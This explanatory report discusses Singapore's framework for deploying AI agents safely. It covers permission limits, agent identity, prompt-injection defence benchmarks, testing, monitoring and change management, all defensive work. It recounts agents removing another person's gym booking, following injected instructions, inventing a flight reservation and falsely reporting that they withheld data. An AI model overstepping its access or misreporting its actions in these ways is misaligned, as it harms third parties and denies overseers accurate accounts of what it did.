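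That paper proposes an alternative, the "action envelope". An accountable person decides in advance which actions agents may take at full speed, and each must be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. People audit these actions afterwards. Actions outside the envelope need approval or are unavailable to the agents. For example, a security agent could disconnect a computer that is leaking data, because someone can reconnect it later.

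IMDA's checkpoints for irreversible actions lead to a similar arrangement, but small actions that don't need approval can add up. Few companies would require approval for a S$20 refund, yet a thousand agents each paying one every minute would spend S$1.2 million an hour. An envelope therefore needs a limit on the total as well as on each action, and software has to enforce both.

Reviewing plans may also make better use of people's attention, since one plan can cover dozens of actions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents but only 3 per cent of its individual requests. The two figures are not directly comparable, since a user may reject a plan because of its style, but they suggest that people engage more with plans. This supports IMDA's suggestion that people edit plans before approving them, as long as the software stops an agent that departs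 from the plan.

Automated reviewers can handle much of the rest, but they also miss things. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

IMDA's approach can therefore work at scale when most actions are reversible and their total effect is capped. It works less well for a company whose agents make many irreversible, high-stakes decisions, because a person still needs time to think about each one. Such a company would have to hire more reviewers or run fewer agents.

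## A payroll agent: identity, payment limits and enforced controls

Software can enforce a spending limit only if it can identify which agent is spending the money and for whom. Companies already use staff logins to record who did what and to keep people out of systems they have no reason to use. IMDA wants deployers to do the same for agents, but accepts that current identity systems are poorly suited to them.

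### Why an agent needs its own identity

A login normally belongs to one person, whose permissions seldom change. Suppose a company gives its payroll agent a single login. The HR director uses the agent to pay salaries, so the login needs access to every salary record. Employees use the same agent to ask about their own payslips. If one of them asks what her manager earns, the agent queries the database with the same login, which has permission to read the manager's salary.

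The agent may also create sub-agents, perhaps one to check expense claims and another to work out pension contributions. If they all share the agent's login, nobody can tell from the records which of them made a mistake, and the expense checker can make payments even though it only needs to read receipts. Fixed permissions are also a problem, because the agent may need to make payments for only one hour a month, but an ordinary permission lasts until somebody removes it.

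Technology companies are adapting their products. IMDA points to identity systems for agents from Microsoft and Alibaba, and to the use of OAuth 2.1 in MCP. OAuth is a standard that lets a user give one program limited access to another without handing over a password. While these tools mature, IMDA recommends some interim rules on identity:

- Each agent has a unique identity that others can verify cryptographically, so that another program cannot pose as it.
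- A person, a department or a supervising agent is responsible for it.
- Records show in what capacity it acted, for example independently or for a particular user.
- A central system issues all identities and permissions, tracks them and removes those no longer in use.

A supervising agent cannot answer for a mistake, so the chain of responsibility still has to end with a person or a department.

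An agent's authority should be narrow, expire after a set time or session, and not pass to anyone else. As a rule of thumb, people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. This solves the payslip problem because an agent acting for the employee has only her permissions, so it cannot look up her manager's salary. The rule is harder to apply when an agent works for two people at once. The safest option is to allow only actions that both people are permitted to take, but that may be too little to finish the job.

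Singapore's government is building a central register to track the owners and activities of AI agents that 150,000 public officers use, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Singapore to create registry for AI agents*. The Star's *Singapore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers* (2026) reports that the register is part of AI Assistant Desk, a set of tools that some officers were testing in June. Such a register should make it easier to find forgotten agents like the wholesaler's old payment agent, as long as agents cannot get access without registering.

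### Terminal 3's monthly payroll

A case study in IMDA's framework describes how Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company that sells privacy technology, applies several of these rules to the agent that runs its own payroll. Each month the agent calculates gross and net pay and compulsory contributions, checks expense claims, compares account details and pays the salaries.

Before each run, the HR director issues a digital credential, a signed statement of what the agent may do. The signature lets software detect any later change to the text. The credential lists the employee records the agent may use, the contribution rates, and the limits and categories for expense claims. It also caps the month's bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin. Because the credential covers only one payroll cycle, the agent has no standing authority to make payments.

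Terminal 3 keeps salaries, bank details and identity numbers in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a computer's hardware that other software on the machine cannot read, and does all calculations with personal data there. The agent receives only reference codes and brief reasons for any problem. It might receive a message that employee 0417's claim exceeds the daily cap, but not the employee's identity or salary.

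Every action the agent attempts also goes through the TEE, which checks it against the credential and blocks anything the credential doesn't allow. A tamper-proof log records each step, including blocked ones.

Some invented figures show what the ceiling can and cannot do. Suppose that base salaries come to S$500,000 and the director allows a margin of 5 per cent:

ceiling = S$500,000 × 1.05 = S$525,000

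If an error turns a salary of S$6,000 into S$66,000, the total transfer rises to S$560,000 and the TEE blocks it. If the error turns the same salary into S$16,000, the total is S$510,000 and the transfer goes through. The margin allows for expense claims, but it also lets through mistakes of up to S$25,000 in total.

If every amount is correct but S$10,000 of salary goes to the wrong account, the total is still S$500,000, so even a ceiling with no margin would let it through. Catching this error requires a payee check. Just before the money leaves, software must compare the account on each payment with the one on file for that employee, and hold any payment that does not match. Terminal 3 includes comparing account details among the agent's tasks, but its description of the credential does not mention approved accounts. The check would be most reliable inside the TEE, because the TEE holds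 the account numbers and the agent could not skip a check there.

A payee check still depends on the file being right. If a fraudster has persuaded HR to change an employee's bank details, the payment will match the file, so any change to bank details needs a telephone call to confirm it, as at the wholesaler. The log would help investigators establish which credential authorised the payment, but it could not recover the money.

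Terminal 3 says its design eliminates the risk of sensitive data leaking from the agent's context. This is plausible for data the agent never receives, but the reasons attached to flagged claims still reveal a little about employees. The case study has no figures on how many actions the system has blocked or how many wrong payments it has missed. Terminal 3 also sells this kind of technology. A deployer could get much of the benefit without special hardware, since ordinary payment software could enforce the same S$525,000 ceiling. The TEE mainly adds protection against someone who has taken control of the server it runs on.

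### Structural, prompt-layer and runtime controls

The ceiling is a structural control because it holds whatever the model decides. An instruction to "never pay out more than S$525,000" would be a prompt-layer control, which the model might fail to follow. In version 1.5, IMDA adds that instructions tend to vary from user to user. Two teams may word the same policy differently, but a rule in the payment system applies to both teams' agents. Structural controls can also fix the order of work. For example, the software can keep the salary payment step locked until somebody has checked the expense claims.

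A rule can check whether a transfer exceeds S$525,000, but no list of words identifies every abusive message. IMDA accepts that where a risk is hard to capture in a rule, a model-based safeguard, in which a model judges the content, can work best.

Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, has an agent called TracyAI that answers long security questionnaires for a financial institution in Hong Kong, using past questionnaires and policy documents. A language model judges whether each draft answers the question and whether the evidence supports it, and automated metrics also score the draft. If a draft has not passed both tests after three rounds, the system stops.

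During development, TracyAI sometimes relied on expired documents. A model that only compares an answer with its evidence would miss this, because the answer may accurately repeat an outdated certificate. Cyber Sierra solved the problem by recording the documents' versions, expiry dates and relationships to one another, so that software selects only current ones. The company reports that a task that used to take more than 100 hours now takes 15 minutes, but gives no error rate for the answers.

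Stability Solutions, a data infrastructure company, depends more on judgement. It gives its 26 internal agents access to as much company information as possible. When it built Howard, an agent that answers questions from outsiders, it added three safeguards. Howard has a separate memory, employees vet outsiders' messages before Howard receives them, and its configuration includes rules against disclosing secrets.

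The separate memory is potentially the strongest of these safeguards, since Howard cannot reveal what it does not have. But the internal agents choose what goes into it, and a poor choice could let a stranger obtain a trade secret. It would be safer to use a fixed set of documents that an employee had approved for publication. Internal agents could also be attacked, since they may read e-mails or web pages from outside. The company expects to stop vetting messages as Howard improves, and would then rely more on the other two safeguards.

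Runtime controls operate while an agent is working. A rate limit, for example, restricts how often the agent can use a tool. Suppose the payroll agent gets no reply from the bank and sends the S$500,000 transfer again. Each transfer is below the ceiling, so if the software checks them separately, it will approve both and everyone will be paid twice. A limit of one transfer per cycle would prevent this. Input validation checks data before the system acts on it, and could reject a negative salary or an account number with a missing digit.

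For MCP, IMDA recommends allowing the agent to connect only to servers on a trusted list. This protects payroll data from an unknown server that would copy it to an outsider. Content from a trusted server can still be unsafe, because a reliable e-mail server will also deliver an attacker's e-mail. A server's owner may also change its code after the deployer has approved it. IMDA also suggests using the MCP connection as a control point, where software can log traffic and filter out sensitive data.

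### Testing defences against prompt injection

Researchers have compared these types of control by attacking agents with prompt injections. They measured how often the attack succeeded and how often the agent still completed the user's task. Prompt-level defences add warnings or markers to the text. Model-level defences train the agent's model to resist injected instructions. Filters use another model to detect those instructions. System-level defences restrict the agent's actions from outside the agent.

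*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) compared five system-level defences, including its own, on 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The agents performed office, messaging, banking and travel tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test. Each model faced 929 combinations of task and attack.

| Defence | What the software enforces | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tokens (units of text) per task |
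|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 16.66% | 50.2% | 28,000 |
| Progent | A list of permissions | 4.85% | 40.6% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | A plan of tool calls made in advance | 3.12% | 35.7% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | A planned sequence and a checklist of inputs | 1.54% | 34.9% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | A program that tracks where each value came from | 0.14% | 27.2% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | Changes fixed in advance, with details from the user's request | 0% | 29.0% | 17,100 |

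All five defences greatly reduced successful attacks but made the agents less useful. Agents with the two most secure defences completed little more than half as many tasks as undefended agents. CapLite added little overhead, while agents with CaMeL used more than three times as many tokens as undefended agents.

In every system except CapLite, the agent's own model writes the permissions, plan or program that the software enforces, so a bad rule can let an attack through. Using a larger model did not solve this. Within one model family, attacks against Progent succeeded 3.0 per cent of the time with the smallest model and 14.2 per cent with the largest. However, 13 of the 15 models were small, and leading commercial models may write better rules.

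CapLite takes its rules from the tools' technical descriptions and the user's request. It sets limits on which changes the agent may make before the agent reads any outside material. A payment can go ahead only if the user has stated the recipient and the amount. This would stop the S$10,000 payment to the wrong account if the HR director had stated the right one. But typing every employee's account number into a request is tedious, and when a detail is missing, CapLite has to ask for it. Terminal 3's credential could supply the missing details if the director also signed a list of approved accounts.

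Other system-level defences are weak against this error. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 papers on defences and tested eight defences with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The agent had to use information it found during its tasks, such as an account number in a document. Progent and another system-level defence, Melon, almost eliminated attacks that made the agent call a forbidden tool. But neither gave significant protection when an attacker changed a detail such as the account number, because the agent was still using a permitted tool for a permitted purpose.

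The defences again had serious drawbacks. With Progent, the agent completed fewer than 30 per cent of tasks even when nobody was attacking it. Another defence, Task Shield, made the agent take about three times as long. The prompt-level defences barely slowed the agent but offered little security.

Prompt-level defences did much better in a test of agents that work through a command line, which lets them run almost any instruction on a computer. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) told agents to follow only the user's original task and repeated the reminder after every step. On tasks chosen because agents were especially vulnerable to attack, this cut the attack success rate from 58.2 to 14.3 per cent. Versions of Progent and CaMeL adapted to the command line did not measurably improve the rate. With one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, it rose from 6.5 to 27.1 per cent under the adapted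 Progent.

This is the best evidence against always preferring structural controls, but Nguyen and colleagues caution that the result applies only to their own adaptations. A command line is also a hard case for permissions, because a single tool can read files, delete them and send them elsewhere. The researchers replayed attacks that had succeeded on the command line in two commercial coding products with more clearly separated tools, and only 22.4 per cent succeeded again. Those products differ in other ways too, but the result is consistent with IMDA's advice to give agents narrow tools.

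The attacks in *INFUSE* were also written in advance, whereas a real attacker can adapt. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites research in which adapted attacks raised success rates against defences inside the model's text from near zero to over 90 per cent. Its own adapted attack on a system-level defence succeeded only 2.6 per cent of the time, compared with 4.2 per cent for a standard attack. But it tested one fairly weak attack on one weak model, so a better attacker might do more damage. The defence also needed about 15 times as many calls to the model, and it cut the share of tasks completed in an office application from 56.3 to 28.5 per cent.

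Training a model to resist injection can help considerably. Nguyen and colleagues found that the larger version of Meta-SecAlign, a Meta Llama model trained this way, reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 29.6 to 7.8 per cent. Filters have a more mixed record. In *AutoDojo* (2026), the PIGuard filter stopped every standard attack on the DeepSeek-v4-Pro model, but when there was no attack it cut the share of tasks completed from 89.5 to 54.4 per cent. Attacks adapted to the defence still succeeded 8.2 per cent of the time.

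Defences may not have to make agents less useful. *AgentVisor* (2026) reports that its system-level defence cut the success rate of one type of attack on GPT-4o from 45.14 to 0.69 per cent, while agents still completed 63 to 78 per cent of tasks in its tests with injected material. These are the developers' own results, and Wang and colleagues' experiment suggests that such figures can fall when tasks depend on what the agent reads.

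On balance, the research supports IMDA's preference where a deployer can say in advance what the agent may do. Payroll is a nearly ideal case because it involves the same few kinds of action every month and loses little from strict rules. A coding agent with a command line needs more freedom, so its deployer should probably combine a sandbox with a resistant model and clear instructions. In both cases, something has to check the details the agent enters into a tool, as well as whether it has permission to use the tool.

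### Payments between companies

Terminal 3 issues the credential for its payroll and runs the hardware that checks it, but a shopping agent has to deal with shops and payment companies that have no such connection to its user. Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy running shoes for up to S$150. The shop needs to know that the agent represents her, and the payment company needs evidence that she agreed to the amount.

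IMDA recommends standardised protocols for financial transactions like this one. It refers deployers to OpenAI's Agentic Commerce Protocol, Alipay's Agentic Mobile Protocol and Google's Universal Commerce Protocol, but does not compare them or say what evidence of consent a protocol should carry.

Even a protocol that proved the customer's consent would leave a gap like the one in the payroll. The agent could spend S$140 with her permission and still buy from a fraudulent seller, perhaps because of a prompt injection in the product description. Naming the shoe and the shop would give an attacker less opportunity to redirect the purchase, though the customer would then have to do more of the shopping herself. In *AutoDojo*'s banking tasks, attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7 per cent of the time when the user left the agent most free to choose its action, and 13.9 per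 cent when the user specified the task fully.

### The debate on a national registry

On 4 November 2026 Tin Pei Ling, a member of Singapore's Parliament, proposed a national registry that different parties could use to verify an agent's identity and mandate. She argued that agents need to be identifiable and accountable because they now act on people's behalf, according to CNA's *Adjournment motion on national digital identity infrastructure for AI agents* (2026).

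Jasmin Lau, Senior Minister of State for Digital Development and Information, supported the aims without committing the government to a registry. AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026) reports her saying that confidence in an agent depends on knowing its identity, what it may do and who is accountable for it. She also agreed that agents should work across platforms without creating "walled gardens". She said the government would build on emerging standards and then assess whether a registry was necessary. She pointed to Visa's and Google's work on payments, and to the runtime safeguards that Singapore's financial regulator is developing.

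IMDA is exploring with Google and the internet companies GoDaddy, Infoblox and Cloudflare whether the Domain Name System (DNS) could be another way to identify agents. DNS is the directory that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. A company controls the DNS records for its own web address, so it could list its agents there. A shop could then check whether an agent claiming to represent a bank was on that bank's list.

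DNS is better suited to establishing who an agent is than what it may do, because an agent's identity may last for years, while Terminal 3's credential lasts for one payroll. A national registry of every mandate would need constant updates and would reveal a great deal about people's business. It would be more practical for a registry to confirm who is responsible for an agent and for a signed credential to set out each task.

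If Singapore waits for standards, it will not build a system that foreign shops and banks ignore, but companies may meanwhile settle on incompatible systems, which Tin wanted to avoid. Neither DNS nor a registry would detect an agent compromised by a prompt injection, because the agent's identity would still be genuine, so the company would still need the payment ceiling and the payee check.

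## Government coding assistants: testing, gradual rollout and monitoring

A safeguard such as a payment limit or payee check can have a fault that nobody notices until money has left the account. IMDA therefore advises deployers to test agents and their safeguards before launch, release them gradually and monitor them afterwards. GovTech did this when it gave coding assistants to its programmers.

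### GovTech's two phases

GovTech introduced Windsurf and the agent mode of GitHub Copilot in October 2025 and added Anthropic's Claude Code in April 2026. According to its case study in IMDA's framework, GovTech tested for common failures and threats, including hallucination, attempts to manipulate an agent and compromised MCP servers. It then limited who could use the assistants, which tools the assistants could call and which systems they could work on. IMDA suggests limiting the same three things in any gradual rollout.

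| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| **Users** | GovTech's own staff, whom it could train | Programmers in other agencies, then vendors and contractors |
| **Tools** | The assistants' built-in abilities, with no MCP servers | Approved MCP servers, starting with the design tool Figma and later others such as GitLab, which stores code |
| **Systems** | Systems with less access to data, and no critical infrastructure | Not specified |

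If an assistant had deleted something in the first phase, it would have damaged a minor system. The ban on MCP servers also closed one route for prompt injections, although an assistant could still have read text planted in the code.

During the first phase, GovTech built central logging and monitoring for the second phase. It also tried out a way for programmers to connect to approved MCP servers from a container, an environment closed off from the rest of the computer. GovTech had testers attack these safeguards. The second phase was just beginning when IMDA published version 1.5 in May.

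GovTech's lessons were mostly about convenience. Programmers had to approve too many actions, so GovTech let them use sandboxes built into their operating systems, where an assistant can run some commands without approval. The containers were cumbersome, so GovTech replaced them where it could with the coding tools' own sandboxes and an MCP gateway managed by the internet company Cloudflare. People are less likely to look for ways around controls that don't slow them down. But the replacements make GovTech more dependent on its vendors' products, and GovTech does not say whether its testers also attacked the new arrangement.

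GovTech doesn't report how many people took part or how often the assistants failed. Even a perfect first phase couldn't have answered the main questions about the second, because an agency can't learn how assistants behave with MCP servers while those servers are banned.

### What to test

IMDA lists four things to test. For an assistant that has to repair a faulty login page, they might be:

- **Task completion:** whether the repair works and leaves the rest of the website intact.
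- **Policy compliance:** whether the assistant asks for approval before releasing the repair, if the company's procedure requires it.
- **Tool calls:** whether it edits the right file and runs the tests before the release.
- **Robustness:** what it does when the test server is down or two bug reports contradict each other.

Testers need to check each step of the workflow because an agent can reach the right result despite taking a wrong step, as the refund agent did when it opened another customer's file.

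They also need to test agents together. An agent that writes code and another that reviews it may both do well in separate tests, but if the first adds a comment that the security team has already approved a change, the second may skip its review. IMDA also recommends testing what happens to the other agents when an attacker compromises one of them.

The test environment should resemble the real one as closely as possible, but an agent with real tools can do damage during a test. A common compromise is to give the agent a working copy of each system, filled with invented data.

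### How many runs are enough

IMDA recommends repeating tests, especially where a rare failure would be serious, but does not say how many times. If an agent fails in a share *p* of its runs, and the runs are independent, then:

chance of no failures in *n* runs = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

An agent that fails once in 1,000 runs has a 90 per cent chance of getting through 100 runs without a failure, so a clean set of 100 is weak evidence. To be 95 per cent confident that failures are rarer than 1 in 1,000, a tester needs enough clean runs that an agent with that failure rate would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of producing them:

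0.999ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

About 3,000 runs without a failure are therefore enough. If one run fails, the tester needs about 4,700 runs in total, with no other failures, to reach the same conclusion. Ten runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above 26 per cent.

A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may still be too high, since assistants that carry out 5,000 tasks a day would fail about five times a day. The test runs also have to cover the variety of real work, because 3,000 repairs of the same login page provide little information about other tasks. The calculation does not apply to deliberate attacks, because attackers search for wording that makes the assistant fail.

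Few companies will run 3,000 realistic tests of every task, which is a good reason to release an agent gradually. If 100 programmers each give an assistant ten tasks a day, it will have attempted 3,000 tasks in three days. These tasks are more varied than most test sets, but they count as evidence only if somebody would notice a failure.

### Google and the Singapore government test computer use agents

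In August 2025, Google, GovTech, IMDA and the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) began a four-month trial of computer use agents. CSA's *AI Agents* (2026) describes three uses.

The first was checking government websites. The testers had planted faults, including inactive pages and filler text, and the agent identified them correctly. Planting faults is a good method because the testers know what the agent should find.

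In the second, the agent tested the safety of chatbots by typing in hostile prompts and recording the replies. IMDA reports that the agent handled different languages and formats well but struggled to copy long replies, because it reads the screen through screenshots. A chatbot could therefore pass a test it should have failed if the copy left out the harmful part of its reply. Fintech News Singapore's *Singapore AI Agents Sandbox Reveals Efficiency Gains but Also Significant Risks* adds that the model's own content filters interrupted early tests by blocking the hostile prompts.

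This use also exposed the agent to an unusual attack, because it had to read whatever a chatbot replied. The testers built a malicious chatbot whose replies contained instructions, and the agent sometimes followed an instruction to visit a web address. IMDA suggests restricting such an agent to a list of permitted websites.

In the third use, the agent helped people apply for social assistance. The testers gave it personal details that the application did not require, to see whether it would leave them out. It often included them, though IMDA gives no figure. The agent's logged reasoning showed that it sometimes judged the details relevant and sometimes assumed that it had to use everything it received. IMDA says such findings help a deployer write more specific instructions. Withholding unnecessary details from the agent, where practical, is more reliable.

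CSA concludes that agents can "reliably perform large-scale safety testing" but concedes that the method makes some errors. Without error rates, it is hard to know how reliable the method is. Google helped run the trial and sells agents, so the failures it helped report are more persuasive than the favourable findings.

### City Developments and Knovel test data access

City Developments Limited (CDL), a Singapore property company, has an internal agent that answers employees' questions about the business. CDL's main worry was that an employee might use the agent to get data they had no right to see. Knovel Engineering, an AI consultancy, tested for this risk in the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a programme in which testing firms examine real AI systems.

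According to IMDA, Knovel used seven user accounts and four business areas, which gives 28 combinations to check. Its testers logged in with restricted accounts and held long conversations that moved gradually towards forbidden data. For instance, a user with access only to property data might start with general questions about the company's performance and later ask about a hotel's fourth-quarter revenue.

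Knovel then compared the answers with those that authorised users received. If an agent gives a restricted user a revenue figure, the comparison shows whether the agent leaked the real figure or hallucinated one.

The testers also tried to exploit the agent's helpfulness. They showed it partly correct versions of its own instructions and tool calls to see whether it would reveal the real ones by correcting the mistakes.

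IMDA does not report whether any data leaked, so the case is more useful as a template than as evidence about CDL's agent. If a company copied the test and found no leaks in ten conversations for each of the 28 combinations, it could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that leaks occur in fewer than about 1.1 per cent of such conversations. The company would depend much less on how the agent handles a clever question if the database itself applied each user's permissions, as with the payroll agent that has only the employee's own access.

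### Singapore and South Korea test for leaks

Agents can also leak data when nobody is trying to trick them. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea, which evaluate AI systems for their governments. Each institute designed six office, customer service or personal tasks. In one, an agent had to arrange a meeting with another company and send everyone a summary of the last meeting. The notes included a reminder, meant only for the agent's own side, to consider suing the other company.

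Both institutes ran all 12 tasks with three large models, which they do not name, and ran each task ten times per model. They built their testing software separately, to see whether they would get the same results. Another model played the user and judged each run against a list of between five and 15 criteria. The table gives the share of runs that met every criterion for both correctness and safety:

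| | Singapore's tasks, run by Singapore | Singapore's tasks, run by Korea | Korea's tasks, run by Singapore | Korea's tasks, run by Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 16.7% | 15.0% | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| **Model B** | 58.3% | 35.0% | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| **Model C** | 23.3% | 26.7% | 19.2% | 18.3% |

These figures look poor partly because the standard is strict. The models met 74 to 94 per cent of the individual correctness criteria and 80 to 100 per cent of the individual safety criteria, but small lapses add up across criteria, as errors do across the steps of a long task.

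The results support testing safety separately from task completion. In one task, a pushy customer wanted to know who supplied his delayed laptop and at what price. In all ten of Singapore's runs of this task, two of the models met every correctness criterion but broke at least one safety criterion. An agent can also look safe only because it failed before writing an e-mail that could leak anything. Baek and colleagues therefore excluded safety criteria that a run never reached, and counted how often this happened.

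Model B scored 58.3 per cent on Singapore's tasks in one institute's software and 35.0 per cent in the other's, even though the two institutes had agreed on the tasks and criteria in advance. A deployer should therefore be wary of relying on a score from someone else's test environment.

Unrealistic test conditions were also a problem. In a flight-booking task, one agent could not open the booking site, concluded that it was in a "demo/test environment" and made up a reservation. Such cases were rare, but a test is less informative if the agent behaves differently because it recognises that it is being tested.

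Singapore had already led part of a larger exercise in 2025, with other members of an international network of AI safety institutes. *International joint testing exercise*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that Singapore's part covered data leaks and fraud, with about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. Each in its best language, the two models tested passed about 57 and 35 per cent of tasks. In an earlier exercise based on conversation, the best pass rates had reached about 99 per cent. The exercises used different models and topics, but the gap suggests that a model that is safe in conversation can be much less safe as an agent.

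The 2025 exercise also tested models as judges. They disagreed with human assessors in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases, and in most languages they were more lenient. This is a serious obstacle to testing at scale, because people cannot feasibly read 3,000 long logs, and a judge that disagrees with them about a quarter of the time cannot establish that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 runs.

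IMDA recommends using different methods for different parts of the log. Ordinary software can check structured tool calls, for example to see whether an e-mail had an attachment, and a model or a person can assess the reasoning. Narrow questions also help. Baek and colleagues asked their judge whether an e-mail disclosed any access keys, rather than "sensitive information", because the broader term would have left more room for interpretation. They also had people review a tenth of the runs.

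### The October 2026 starter kit and accredited testers

On 14 October 2026, IMDA launched the Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability, a companion to its earlier kit for applications such as chatbots. Chee reported that IMDA consulted Singapore's AI Safety Institute and more than 20 companies that deploy or test agents, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Singtel.

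At the launch, IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, mentioned an agent in Australia that had to book a gym class. It found a weakness in the booking system and removed somebody else from the waitlist. The kit has four steps, according to AsiaOne, and this incident is a convenient way to illustrate them:

1. **Identify the risks.** One is that the agent will change other people's bookings.
2. **Design the tests.** The testers could build a copy of the booking system with a full class and the same weakness, and ask the agent to get a place.
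3. **Analyse the results and logs.** A confirmed place looks like a success, so the testers have to check in the log how the agent got it.
4. **Monitor and retest.** After launch, the company could set an alert for any attempt to change another member's booking, and repeat the tests when the model or the booking system changes.

The method depends heavily on the first step. A tester who had not thought of the waitlist might never have included one in the test. Testers can partly guard against this by reading logs for anything odd, as well as for the expected risks.

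Ng also named the first five firms in the AI tester accreditation scheme that the government had announced in May: AIDX Tech, Knovel, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. The AI Verify Foundation, an IMDA subsidiary, runs the scheme and evaluates each firm's technical ability, operations and finances. Accreditation lasts one year. Ng cautioned that accreditation covers specific skills, so a customer with a group of interacting agents should check that its tester has the right ones.

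The foundation accredits testing firms, not the agents they test. A company could hire an accredited firm for a narrow test and advertise the result, so its customers should ask what the firm tested and how many times. Testers that depend on repeat business also have a reason to be lenient, and a thorough yearly review could help counter that incentive.

### Monitoring agents in use

IMDA advises deployers to decide what their logs are for before deciding what to record. Deployers might use logs to stop an agent in the middle of a mistake, find the cause of a fault or carry out a regular audit. IMDA says they should prioritise logging high-risk actions, such as payments and database changes.

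IMDA also recommends monitoring the conversation with the user, the tool calls and the model's reasoning. If a coding assistant deletes the wrong folder, these records can show whether the programmer named the wrong one, the model misunderstood the instruction or the tool received a faulty input. No one, including the agent, should be able to delete the record of a failure.

Because agents produce far more logs than people can read, software has to pick out what deserves attention. IMDA describes three kinds of alert:

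- **Fixed thresholds** respond to defined events, such as an attempt at unauthorised access or too many repeated tool calls within a set time.
- **Anomaly detection** uses statistics or machine learning to find behaviour that differs from the usual pattern.
- **Monitoring agents** watch other agents in real time and flag anything inconsistent.

Fixed thresholds are predictable but miss problems that nobody anticipated. Anomaly detection can find those problems but raises many false alarms. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which ten are harmful. A detector that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless actions would produce about 1,000 false alarms a day, and fewer than one alert in 100 would be real. The people checking the alerts would soon tire, as do people who approve an agent's requests.

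A monitoring agent can take context into account. For example, it can detect that an assistant assigned to fix a login page has started reading salary files. However, like the wholesaler's second agent, it may share the blind spots of the agent it watches and be compromised by the same prompt injection.

IMDA recommends deciding in advance how to respond to each type of alert. A minor one can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one may justify pausing the agent until a person has looked at it. If an agent fails catastrophically or an attacker takes it over, the deployer may have to shut it down and switch to a fallback. An agent stopped halfway through moving a database may leave some records in the old system and some in the new, so the fallback plan should cover unfinished work.

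An alert can also come too late. If an assistant deletes a database, a warning one second later helps only with the recovery. For irreversible actions, a deployer needs a control that applies beforehand, such as withholding permission or requiring approval.

### How far to trust an agent's reasoning

The reasoning log helped to explain why Google's agent put unnecessary details into an application. However, IMDA warns that such logs may not accurately reflect an agent's reasoning, which would make them less useful.

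Baek and colleagues found clear mismatches between what agents wrote and what they did. In a refund task, an agent noted that it must not tell the customer about the internal risk flags on the account. It listed the flags in a message to the customer, then recorded that it had not revealed them. A monitor that read only the agent's notes would have concluded that the agent had followed the policy.

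In the flight-booking task, an agent clicked the payment button and reported a payment confirmation that did not appear in the data it received. It then added two flights to the user's calendar and told the user that the booking was complete. Both errors were easy to identify from the messages and tool results. Reasoning that fits the agent's actions but leaves out their real cause is harder to detect.

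Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

Deployers should still log the agent's reasoning, because it can reveal a misunderstanding that would otherwise take days to find. But they should use tool calls and the state of the affected systems to establish what happened, and treat the agent's explanation as a clue to why it happened. An alert based on a forbidden tool call will work even if the reasoning is misleading or absent.

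### Managing changes

Test results may not hold after an agent changes. IMDA warns that small changes to a complex system can have large effects, and suggests that deployers define in advance what should trigger a review, such as a new model or tool, a new business use, worse performance or a change in the law.

The depth of the review depends on the risk. Minor changes, such as refining a prompt, may get a light review, while a model update or an increase in autonomy may need a full one. A critical change that affects high-stakes decisions may require a new risk assessment immediately.

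Treating prompt changes as minor is questionable. In Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer's pricing experiment, a change of emphasis in the instructions was enough to raise prices. It would be safer to rerun a standard set of automated tests after every change and reduce only the human review for changes that seem minor. Automated tests are easy to repeat, and a deployer often can't tell that a change is minor without testing it.

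If a company replaces an agent's model after 3,000 clean runs, it can reuse the tests but should not assume that the failure rate is unchanged. Structural controls such as access permissions carry over better because they do not depend on the model.

Deployers that rent an agent may not know when its model changes. Their contracts should require the vendor to give notice, and they can repeat a few fixed tests every day to catch unannounced changes. So few runs would reveal a sudden drop in performance but not a rise in failures from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500.

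## OpenClaw: the framework applied to an open-source agent

OpenClaw is an AI agent that anyone can download for free. Its users have no contract with a vendor, whereas a company that rents an agent can at least ask the vendor to announce changes. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw*, published on 14 May 2026, applies the framework's four parts to the agent. Version 1.5 of the framework includes a summary of the paper.

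OpenClaw is a personal assistant that people control through chat applications such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. It runs on the user's computer or a rented server and uses a language model, usually from an outside company, to plan its work. It can read and write files, run commands, browse the web and send e-mails. It keeps a long-term memory, and users can add "skills", which are files of instructions and code for particular jobs.

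Suppose an office manager installs OpenClaw on her work laptop and connects it to her e-mail and her team's Slack channel. From the train, she can ask it to find last month's invoices, add them up and e-mail the total to the accountant.

### From hobby project to mass use

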